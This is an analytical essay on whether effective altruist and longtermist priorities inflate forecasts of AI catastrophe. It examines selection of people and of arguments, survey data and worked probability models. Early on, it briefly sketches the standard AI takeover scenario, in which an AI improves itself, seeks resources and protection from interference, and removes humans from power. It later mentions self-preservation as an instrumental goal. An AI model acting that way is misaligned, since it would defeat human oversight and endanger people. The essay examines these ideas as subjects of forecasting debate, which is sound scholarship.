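# Feedback between longtermist AI priorities and AI risk forecasts

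## How priorities and forecasts could influence each other

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Many longtermists give top priority to work on artificial intelligence (AI) because they think AI has a substantial chance of ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Critics, some of them in the same community, suspect that this priority also influences forecasts of the risk. Their feedback charge is that a community committed to AI work will recruit and trust people with high estimates of the danger, so its forecasts will rise whatever the evidence, and the higher forecasts will deepen the commitment.

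Many of the institutions involved grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It initially favoured charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poor countries. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a first wave focused on global health, poverty and animals, a second that turned to longtermism around 2020 to 2022, and a third, from 2024, focused much more narrowly on AI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, increased its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, but most EA funding in 2022 still went to global health and wellbeing.

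The rationalist community, which overlaps with EA, formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. People there try to reason better, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs, and AI catastrophe was a central topic years before most academics took it seriously. Thorstad says EA turned to longtermism both because of the argument that the future could hold an enormous number of people and because longtermism came partly from the rationalists and the transhumanists (people who hope to transcend human limits through technology), who had always cared about such futures. He adds that this origin does not mean the ideas lack arguments.

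### What the forecasts are about

Extinction means that no humans remain, while existential catastrophe is a wider category. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use a looser definition that covers premature extinction and any other irreversible outcome about as bad. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines definitions based on lost value or lost potential. Any probability estimate depends on which outcome is being forecast. Someone who expects AI systems to take permanent control but leave people alive would give a low figure for extinction and a high one for existential catastrophe.

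Reasoning from the inside view means working through the mechanism. In the standard AI takeover story, for example, an AI system as capable as a person improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability, seeks resources and protection from interference because these help with almost any goal, and finally removes humans from power. Reasoning from the outside view means setting the mechanism aside and asking how comparable cases turned out. Greaves and MacAskill do this for humanity's lifespan. Mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years, which suggests at least a million for humans. But humans are very unusual mammals, so they also consider larger benchmarks, up to the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable. The estimate varies a thousandfold depending on the comparison. The problem is worse for AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper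 for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite critics who hold that no comparison class exists.

A careful forecaster also allows for the chance that the inside-view model is wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 80%. The forecaster thinks the model has a 50% chance of being roughly right, and would estimate 5% if it is wrong. The all-things-considered probability is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%. Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has what he calls a weak impression that some of the people most worried about AI skip this step.

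### Why so much hangs on a probability

The case for AI work rests on its expected benefit, *p* × *f* × *N*, where *p* is the probability of an AI catastrophe, *f* is the fraction of that risk which a given sum of money removes, and *N* is the number of lives at stake. If *f* and *N* stay fixed, lowering *p* from 10% to 0.1% reduces the expected benefit by a factor of 100.

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative compared with expert estimates of 1–10%. They guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which would lower the absolute risk by 0.001 percentage points. The right-hand column below gives the lives saved per $100 under their three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The same arithmetic gives the 10% column and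 the last row, which counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive. By comparison, they estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Lives at stake | Saved per $100 if *p* = 10% | Saved per $100 if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 100 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 10,000 | 100 |
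| 8 × 10⁹ (people now alive) | 0.8 | 0.008 |

In the last row the forecast decides the matter: AI work beats bednets about thirtyfold at 10% and loses to them at 0.1%. In the rows above, it wins at either figure, by a factor of at least 4,000. So a strong longtermist who accepts the other inputs does not need an inflated forecast to rank AI above malaria. (Those inputs are shaky. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety, which makes *f* a guess as well.)

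A high *p* still strengthens the argument considerably. Many people distrust any case that rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and at 10% the probability is no longer tiny. Greaves and MacAskill devote a whole section to this worry. The size of *p* also determines where AI ranks among long-term risks. Greaves and Tarsney note that longtermists usually rank asteroids and supervolcanoes below technological dangers because the absolute risk is lower. The less the case relies on strong longtermism, the more it depends on *p*, and a high *p* can persuade people with no interest in longtermism. Thorstad sees the newest wave of EA moving toward arguments that do without longtermism. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such forecasts as a guide for governments, yet they agree that a 10% chance of extinction over a few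 decades would make AI a top priority for society.

### The loop, step by step

In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group of people, many of them outside academic computer science, concluded that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most academics dismissed them as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If the group was right about the odds, AI was an excellent use of altruistic money and effort, and donors began to fund work on it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient. A close-knit group of EA-aligned donors also pays for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors and where applications rose about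 twentyfold in three years. Many participants in these programmes go on to work in the field. When journalists, ministries or survey teams want to know how dangerous AI is, they ask the people who work on its dangers, and the answers become the estimates that guide the next round of funding and training.

The 1–10% range in Greaves and MacAskill illustrates the last step, and perhaps its limits. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and a poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, each with a median of 5%. In a footnote, they grant that one would expect a selection effect (a distortion caused by who ends up in the sample) among people who chose to work on existential risk, but not a strong one among AI researchers. If the effect were very large, the two medians should have differed. But the two groups were asked different questions, so the matching medians are only weak evidence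 against a very large effect.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe much the same feedback loop from a sociological angle. They treat the overlapping groups as one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and argue that its community-building and research reinforce each other. They trace this through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about "monoculture" from their work. Ethnographic evidence can establish that such links exist, but not how many percentage points they add to a forecast.

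Feedback between priorities and forecasts need not grow without limit. Suppose something other than evidence raises a community's average risk estimate by one percentage point, and each round of feedback adds a fraction *g* of the previous rise. If *g* is below 1, the total rise is 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) points. The estimate would end up 1.25 points too high if *g* were 0.2 and ten points too high if it were 0.9, but nobody appears to have measured *g*.

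Members can also deliberately interfere with the loop. The Future Fund, a longtermist funder financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions) found informative. Beckstead later added to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes would very probably not be paid, because FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the ways the community sustains itself, but this one invited outsiders to judge whether the funder's estimates were wrong, which suggests that the funder wanted more than confirmation.

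### Three explanations for a high number

People who work on AI risk tend to give higher estimates of it than other people do. In the 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, for example, domain experts gave higher figures than superforecasters. Such a gap could have arisen in at least three ways.

People's risk estimates may lead them to commit to AI safety. A student who puts the risk at 20% might enter the field, while one who puts it at one in a million does something else. A poll of the field would then reach mostly worried people, even though neither student had changed their mind. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this to philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists but it would be wrong to infer that most philosophers are.

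Committing to AI as a priority may raise a person's estimate of the risk. Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous. He suspects social incentives are the cause, because he thinks movement leaders there equate high estimates with being rational. He also argues that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. Part of his evidence is his own time at a rationalist camp for young people, which he does not necessarily expect to generalise. People who move to the Bay Area also meet people who know a lot about AI, so their estimates may rise because of what they learn.

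Alternatively, familiarity with the evidence may lead people both to worry about AI risk and to choose a career working on it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

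The survey provides limited evidence for that. Only about a tenth of the people emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as self-preservation, correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor substitute for evidence, since anyone who joins the community picks it up. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

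Field also included a small experiment, which is more informative because the order of events is known. Participants were randomly assigned one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine piece on AI misuse, and rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to count as a clear effect. This doesn't support the evidence explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, because five minutes of reading is very different from years of study. A better test would record people's estimates before they joined the field and again some years later, along with what they had read in between.

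### What the charge has to show

All three histories can be true of the same community, or even the same person. To show that longtermist priorities bias forecasts, a critic has to show that commitment to those priorities affects risk estimates other than through evidence. For example, the commitment could influence who joins the community or how members judge what they see. A researcher who grows more worried because they have learned more is not an example of this bias.

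The critic also has to show that the pressure on forecasters pushes their estimates up, since some of it clearly pushes them down. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to regard the AI safety community with the suspicion one has toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Anyone who wanted those academics' respect had a reason to understate their risk estimate or keep it to themselves.

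The size of any error in a forecast also matters. Correcting a forecast from 10% to 7% changes no ranking in the table, but correcting it to 0.1% puts AI work below bednets for anyone who counts only people alive today. Sempere, who thinks probabilities of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes are probably incorrect, put his own figure at around 10% by 2070 and doubted that the difference mattered much in practice. An inflated figure is not always the community's fault, since random error alone tends to make the top-ranked cause look better than it is.

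Some complaints about AI forecasts don't meet this standard. Müller and Spielkamp write that such estimates are made "seemingly in the service of concrete agenda-setting goals", and that longtermist views attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley. Both claims could be true even if the forecasts were accurate.

### Why a biased origin does not make a belief false

Even if a critic showed that all of these influences exist, it would not follow that the risk is low. Inferring that a belief is false from the way people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters points out that evolution is true even though its defenders built up a stock of ready replies to creationists, much as religious apologists do against their own critics.

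A debunking argument undermines only a reason for trusting a belief, and it works when people would have come to hold that belief whether or not it was true. Say a listener starts with a 10% credence that AI is very dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a community of specialists is nine times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it is not, their alarm brings the listener to even odds. If recruitment and social pressure would have produced the same alarm in either case, it carries no information, and the listener stays at 10% rather than dropping below it. The forum post *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* raises this worry, and suggests that the problem runs through much EA thinking on AI safety and that members underrate it. The specialists' arguments are unaffected, and the listener can still read them. But the forecaster who brought up evolution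 warns that finding one's own side's arguments stronger means little when sympathisers do most of the writing.

Circumstances can shape sceptics' beliefs too. In Field's sample, industry professionals averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. The groups are small, with roughly eighteen people from industry and ten from safety, but industry's scepticism could be explained by people's circumstances, just as critics explain safety researchers' concern. People who earn their living by building AI have an obvious motive to think it safe, and someone who has never encountered the arguments for AI risk would hold the same low estimate whether those arguments were good or bad. Still, a person's job does not determine their opinion. Thorstad took a postdoctoral job at Oxford whose contract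 committed half his time to longtermism, and he came out of it arguing that existential risk is not very high.

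## Selection of people: who joins, who stays and who is called an expert

When people who already have high risk estimates are more likely than others to join a community or stay in it, this selection raises the community's average estimate without changing any individual's.

### How a filter raises an average

Suppose the median person in some large population puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two thirds of people fall between 0.1% and 10%. Everyone above 10% goes to work on AI risk, and no one else does.

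The 10% threshold lies one standard deviation above the median, and about 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Half of those joiners, or 8% of the population, have a higher estimate than the median joiner, who must therefore sit 1.41 standard deviations above the middle. That person's estimate is 1% × 10¹·⁴¹, or about 26%. (The curve also gives some 2% of people an impossible estimate above 100%. Treating them as certain of catastrophe changes neither median.)

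The people who stayed outside have a median estimate of about 0.6%, so a survey comparing the two groups would find a fortyfold gap, even though nobody here has reasoned badly or given in to pressure.

The joiners' median is also a poor guide to what the population thinks. If everyone's estimate were ten times lower and the threshold for joining stayed at 10%, the joiners' median would fall only from 26% to 19%, while their share of the population would fall from 16% to about 2%. The number of people who considered the arguments and then did something else would be more informative, but nobody counts them.

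Real filters are weaker than this one, because people also choose jobs for the salary or because a friend works there. If half of the people who joined did so for reasons unrelated to their estimates, the group's median estimate would be about 12%.

### Entry, exit and certification

The threshold in the example is an entry filter. An exit filter acts on people who have already joined, as those with low estimates lose interest and leave. If everyone who joined with an estimate below 20% eventually left, the group would shrink by about 39% and the median estimate of those remaining would rise to 46%. Certification determines whose estimates are treated as expert. A journalist who takes "an expert on AI risk" to mean someone who works on it will get estimates from the remaining group, whose median is 46%.

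There is some evidence that the causes EA works on affect who joins. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports results from a follow-up to the EA Survey, a recurring poll of people involved in the movement. The follow-up asked respondents whether they would have joined if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, but almost a third thought it more likely that they would not.

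How people come to EA matters too. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, respondents who came through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher priority, and members of LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds. But LessWrong can't explain the later rise of AI in the movement, because the share of respondents who first heard of EA there fell from 39% in 2014 to single digits by 2024, while AI's rating rose steadily. The share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours grew to almost 16% over the same decade, so 80,000 Hours may have taken over some of the selection.

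Exit is harder to observe because people who have left seldom answer surveys. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) covers 398 respondents, of whom 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA. Among those 304, 22% named the way the community ranks causes as a very important reason, and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These were mostly the same complaints, coded under both headings. It is therefore plausible that people who disagree with the community's priorities are more likely to leave. But in the 2024 EA Survey, how likely people thought they were to still be involved in three years hardly varied with how highly they rated AI risk, so if people who care less about AI are leaving in large numbers, they don't expect to beforehand.

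Anyone who draws up a list of experts is certifying them. Even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic AI risks, as Field notes, so the average view on any such list depends on who is included. The same choice affects forecasting tournaments and large polls of AI researchers. People also certify experts informally, by choosing whom to listen to. Someone worried about AI who listens only to people who "reason well about strange futures", and who recognises that ability partly by the worried conclusions it leads to, will mostly hear from people who agree with them. So will a sceptic who listens only to people with no interest in strange futures.

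### The comparison with philosophers of religion

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 66.95% of respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism. Many people online cite this figure as evidence against God, an inference that *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* calls too quick. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 70% accepted or leaned toward theism. So the majority view of "the experts" changes from atheism to theism if only these specialists count as experts.

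AI risk resembles philosophy of religion in who enters the field. Someone who finds theism absurd will rarely spend a career on it, just as people who dismiss AI risk rarely take jobs reducing it. In both fields, the people who know the arguments best are also the most strongly selected, so counting how many of them accept a view can't show how much of their agreement comes from the arguments and how much from selection. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, also cites recent studies suggesting that contextual factors have a non-trivial influence on what philosophers of religion believe.

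EA differs from philosophy of religion in how people's views change after they enter. Most philosophers of religion were reportedly theists before they took up the subject, and those who changed their minds while studying it moved more often toward atheism or agnosticism. This is strong evidence that the theist majority comes from who enters the field, since study seems to move people away from theism. In the EA surveys, people move toward prioritizing AI after they join.

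Theism is also closer to a yes-or-no matter than a risk estimate is. A person can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still think it worth preventing, and for longtermists especially, a 0.1% chance may be enough. If the threshold in the worked example were 0.1% instead of 10%, about 84% of the population would join, and their median estimate would be 1.6%, only slightly above the population's 1%. Strong longtermism should therefore weaken the entry filter. The filter is strictest for people who care mainly about those now alive, since they need a high estimate before they would choose AI work over bednets.

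### What AI risk researchers told one another

A survey confined to the community can show how much disagreement remains among those who got in, but it can't measure selection because it includes no outsiders for comparison. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports on two questions that Rob Bensinger sent in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, and his recipients included its research team, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and academics at Oxford and Berkeley. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, one because humanity did too little technical safety research and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

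Forty-four people replied, a response rate of about 38%. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were roughly 30% and 40%. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. Any selection these people had gone through had not produced a consensus, and some had stayed in the field with estimates well below the 10% threshold of the worked example.

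Bensinger had expected more worry. In 2017 he first predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description, 11 did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since then, but also thought it cast some doubt on his prediction. People outside the community who think its members are all doomsayers may be overestimating their worry even more.

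Because 73 people did not reply, the results could differ a lot from the views of everyone Bensinger asked. About half of the respondents answered 20% or more to the first question. The share among everyone he asked would be about 19% if none of the missing people would have given such an answer, and about 81% if all of them would have. Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had replied at a much higher rate than others. MIRI staff were 15% of recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

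A similar survey from August 2020 produced lower estimates. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied, a higher response rate of 56%. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question did not restrict how AI might cause the catastrophe, which should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. The surveys also defined catastrophe differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, their medians differed by a factor of two to three, even though both surveyed people who work on AI risk and had several organisations in common. An outsider who takes either figure as "what the experts think" is relying heavily on who compiled the list. Both surveys are more than five years old, and the field has grown a great deal since.

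### Priorities, engagement and length of membership

The EA Survey covers far more people, but its questions about causes measure priorities rather than risk estimates. A respondent could rank AI higher than before because their risk estimate rose, because they came to care more about future generations, or because they now thought the problem was easier to work on.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) covers about 1,850 responses from the most recent wave, in 2024. Around 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Self-reported engagement with EA was the strongest predictor of respondents' priorities. The table combines that wave with 2022 figures from Elsey and Moss on which kinds of cause each person rated highest.

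| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating to a longtermist cause only (2022) | 47% | 26% |
| Highest rating to a near-term human cause only (2022) | 13% | 31% |
| Share of resources for longtermist causes (2024) | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Share of resources for near-term human causes (2024) | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Pedersen and Moss found no substantial link between the year someone got involved and how they would divide resources, after controlling for engagement and a few demographic factors. Time in the community could still have an effect. If it makes people more engaged, and engagement shifts their priorities, then controlling for engagement hides part of that effect.

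### Conversion or sorting

The table covers a single survey wave, so it can't show whether engagement converts people to longtermist causes or whether people who already favour those causes become more engaged while others stay less involved. Jobs could produce the second pattern without any persuasion, since someone who cares about AI risk may find more openings within the movement than someone who cares about climate change.

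Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because sorting can't explain a change within one person. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and the 2017 survey. Of these, 36 (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8%) lowered it from that level. If people were just answering inconsistently, about as many should have lowered AI as raised it, so at least some conversion took place.

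Rethink Charity's 2019 figures show the same pattern, though they rely on people's memory of their earlier views. Of 1,944 respondents, 42% had changed their main cause since joining. Most of these switchers had started with global poverty, and a majority now favoured the long-term future, so people who had switched to the long-term future made up more than a fifth of all respondents. Among those who chose the long-term future when forced to pick one broad cause, 55% had switched, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have switched.

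Neither dataset can show how much sorting accompanied the conversion. In a hypothetical group of 200 members, half favour AI and half favour poverty relief. Twenty of the poverty supporters switch to AI, and thirty others leave in frustration. The share favouring AI rises from 50% to 71%, with about ten points coming from conversion and the other eleven from departures. A survey of the remaining 170 would include all the converts but nobody who left, so measuring both effects would require tracking down the people who left.

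### How much the filters matter

Every discipline attracts people who think its subject matters, but this selection distorts polls of AI safety researchers more than polls in most fields. Volcanologists, for example, can check their views against a record of eruptions. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasts depend more on the opinions of people in the field. And while a volcanologist who concludes that a particular mountain is safe has still done useful work, a safety researcher who concludes that the danger from AI is negligible has a good reason to leave the field.

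A better reply is that people will sort themselves by belief if they estimate the risks honestly and carefully and then go where they think they will do the most good. This sorting alone produced the 26% in the worked example. The members have done nothing wrong by sorting themselves this way, and a high average among them is no evidence that their commitment has altered anyone's judgement. But this doesn't make the average any more usable as a survey of informed opinion.

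The 2017 and 2019 surveys show that many members came to EA through global health and later changed their priorities. This is strong evidence against the claim that the movement's interest in AI is explained only by who joined. But feedback could still have played a part, because these members changed their priorities while surrounded by others who had already made the same change. The surveys don't record whether they were persuaded by an argument, new evidence or the people around them.

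## Selection of arguments: which considerations get found and repeated

Someone who changes their mind only in response to good arguments can still reach a distorted estimate if the arguments they have heard are a skewed sample of those that exist. In January 2023, Nuño Sempere gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk.

### Why the known arguments may lean one way

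According to Sempere, a small but intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, would be dangerous. No community has spent as much time looking for arguments that it would not be.

The side that puts less work into its arguments will have fewer good ones. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters imagined pressing people who dismiss AI risk to explain why. Their arguments probably wouldn't be strong, and the people worried about AI would have good rebuttals. If the skeptics had to spend years on the question, their case might be much more competitive. But skeptics rarely join the field, so nobody writes the stronger case.

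If this is right, the known arguments will be skewed toward danger even when each one is sound and everyone involved is honest. Sempere says he doesn't need a conspiracy to explain this, just as he doesn't need one to explain the many medieval proofs of God. He thinks a similar filter affects which evidence comes to light.

The imbalance also affects debates. Some people who worry about AI say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their case, and that they can persuade each one by talking through that person's objection. Sempere points out that a newcomer with one half-developed objection has to argue against everything the community has written. The newcomer would probably lose the argument even if all the newcomers' objections, pooled and properly developed, would win it.

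### Long chains of reasoning

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that rely on imprecise concepts. Many of the arguments he first absorbed seemed to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoning agent, or a much more powerful Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Some of those worries carry over to deep learning, the method behind current AI, but he isn't sure which. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable system would be very dangerous, but doubts that one can infer much from this about the systems of the next decade or two.

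His example of a hidden flaw is in the argument that a tax on land value distorts nobody's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. Many people find this convincing, but somebody has to measure the land's value, and that could introduce inefficiency. Flaws like this are easy to miss unless someone looks for them, so a lopsided search can leave weak arguments unchallenged as well as good ones undiscovered. An argument with five steps, each with a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, has a 59% chance of holding overall. If closer scrutiny reduced each step to 70%, the overall chance would fall to 17%.

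One response is that many routes lead to disaster, so AI risk isn't a single chain. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives estimates that are too low. Sempere felt social pressure to accept this argument outright, when he would rather have given some weight to both views. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, thinks the argument is good but agrees it doesn't settle the matter.

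### Eight arguments against four

Suppose there are twenty independent arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, ten on each side, and each doubles the odds in favor of its side. Someone who starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and hears all twenty will still be at 1%.

Now suppose a community has found eight of the arguments for catastrophe and four of those against. Eight doublings and four halvings multiply the odds by 16, which gives 16 to 99, or about 14%. A newcomer who judges all twelve arguments correctly will also arrive at 14%.

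To correct for the lopsided search, a newcomer needs to know what share of the existing arguments on each side the community found. The table shows what the same list of eight arguments on one side and four on the other would imply under different assumptions. Its figures are calculated as if the missing arguments were equally strong and the estimated totals were exact.

| Share found (for / against) | Implied full set (for / against) | Corrected probability |
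|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 10 / 10 | 1% |
| 80% / 20% | 10 / 20 | 0.001% |
| 80% / 80% | 10 / 5 | 24% |
| 40% / 40% | 20 / 10 | 91% |

Knowing only that one side worked harder is therefore not enough. The last two rows also show that a lopsided list can come from an even search. If the community looked equally hard in both directions and simply hasn't finished, the twelve known arguments understate the risk. (Real arguments overlap, so the true swings would be smaller.)

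A second search can help estimate the shares. Suppose another team, working separately, finds five arguments against catastrophe, and two of them are among the community's four. The community had found 40% of the second team's arguments, so its four are perhaps 40% of the total, which suggests there are ten. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams will find the obvious arguments first.

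Some arguments for high risk are probably missing as well, because anyone who worked out that a catastrophic AI would be surprisingly easy to build would have a good reason not to publish the details. Such omissions bias the published arguments in the opposite direction from Sempere's filter, though outsiders can't tell how many unpublished arguments exist.

### Is the search nearly finished?

Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of AI risk researchers, replied to Sempere that people have been debating AI risk for so long that few important arguments remain undiscovered. He argued that even a tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth.

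A simple model supports him. Suppose each person-year of work uncovers a tenth of the arguments that its side has not yet found, and one side does ten times as much work as the other. After 10 person-years on one side and 1 on the other, the two sides will have found 65% and 10% of their arguments. After 500 and 50, both will have found nearly all of them.

But this assumes that a year of any kind of work can uncover any argument. Bensinger himself thinks people may have put more total effort into arguing against AI risk, but of a shallower kind, suited to winning a casual argument or writing a popular editorial. Fifty years of such work might turn up every quick objection but none that take months to develop. New kinds of AI also raise new questions, so some of the arguments can be recent even though the debate is old.

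The academic literature gives Sempere some support here. Two years after his post, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the case against existential risk from AI, although critics were prominent in the media. So they reconstructed three popular objections themselves. One of these, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is causing now, isn't about the probability of extinction, so it wouldn't change the odds in the worked example. A long list of sceptical writings may therefore contain few arguments that should change a forecast.

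People had collected objections before then. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed and classified them, but compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism and ended by proposing ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. Someone with that aim can still compile a complete catalogue, but has less reason than a sceptic to make each objection as strong as possible.

### Can readers judge for themselves?

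Bensinger also argued that selection effects are everywhere and usually harmless. For example, he said, people probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When a question has had advocates on both sides for decades, he thinks selection usually means having to spend a few more minutes searching for the main arguments. He added that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own reasoning much more than religious apologists do.

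This is a good reply to anyone who wants to dismiss the arguments without reading them. It doesn't help the newcomer in the worked example, who judged all twelve arguments correctly and still arrived at 14%. A few more minutes of searching will only turn up objections that somebody has already developed and published.

When Bensinger first played down the selection argument, Sempere replied that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a public list he wrote in 2018 of reasons to worry less. Another commenter objected that this was a single post, compared with a much larger body of writing about the dangers.

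Bensinger replied that counting how often someone argues for a claim proves nothing without a model of why they do so, since people also produce many arguments for true claims. He noted that MIRI began as an organisation to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became worried only after examining the assumption that this would go well. Still, Sempere's remark about who gets paid is at least the beginning of such a model, since those who are paid have time to look for arguments.

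Bensinger also thought that objections like the commenter's risked making it impossible for anyone to argue credibly for a high estimate. Someone who gave mostly arguments for danger would be assumed to be hiding the others, while someone who gave equal numbers of arguments on each side would be assumed not to be very worried.

Sempere avoids the trap by distinguishing between kinds of evidence. He would still be moved by experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments, but much less by weak or fuzzy arguments. This seems right, because an undiscovered counterargument could undermine a suggestive analogy but not a valid proof. Less conclusive arguments therefore need a larger discount for selection, and many arguments about future AI are fuzzy.

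### Motivation gaps

Selection can affect the quality of arguments as well as their number. In *Motivation gaps*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), an avowed critic of the case for AI existential risk, asks why so much criticism of EA is hostile or lazy. People who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to write carefully, prepare rebuttals and donate to organisations that do the same, while people who think it won't can work on something else. By titotal's estimate, AI safety had about half a billion dollars of funding, and almost no organisations were dedicated to scepticism about existential risk.

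The sceptics who do write therefore tend to have some other motive, such as anger at the movement, political opposition or the fun of mocking strange beliefs, and this affects what they write. Someone who compares the two sides will find polite professionals on one and insults on the other, and may conclude that the sceptics have no case. In titotal's view, this comparison is little evidence of who is right. The people who feared for the ozone layer were correct, and they were also more motivated than those who thought it was no big deal.

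The gap also affects which criticism people repeat. On the EA Forum, a hostile magazine article about the movement drew several follow-up posts, while a peer-reviewed paper by David Thorstad against the idea of runaway AI self-improvement got a modest number of upvotes and a few comments. To correct for this, titotal suggests imagining how strong the sceptical case would be if it had as many full-time advocates as the other side, and giving extra attention to good sceptical work when it appears. The first suggestion is hard to carry out because it requires guessing at arguments that nobody has written.

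Larks, a commenter, doubted that money or motivation turns hostile critics into careful ones. In his view, good work on both sides comes from people dedicated to the truth, and much early work on existential risk brought neither money nor status. Another commenter answered that such people still need a reason to choose this topic. Thorstad's experience fits that answer. Even in his postdoctoral job at Oxford, he needed at least a year to write anything good about EA. Few academics would spend a year learning a subject they expect to be worthless.

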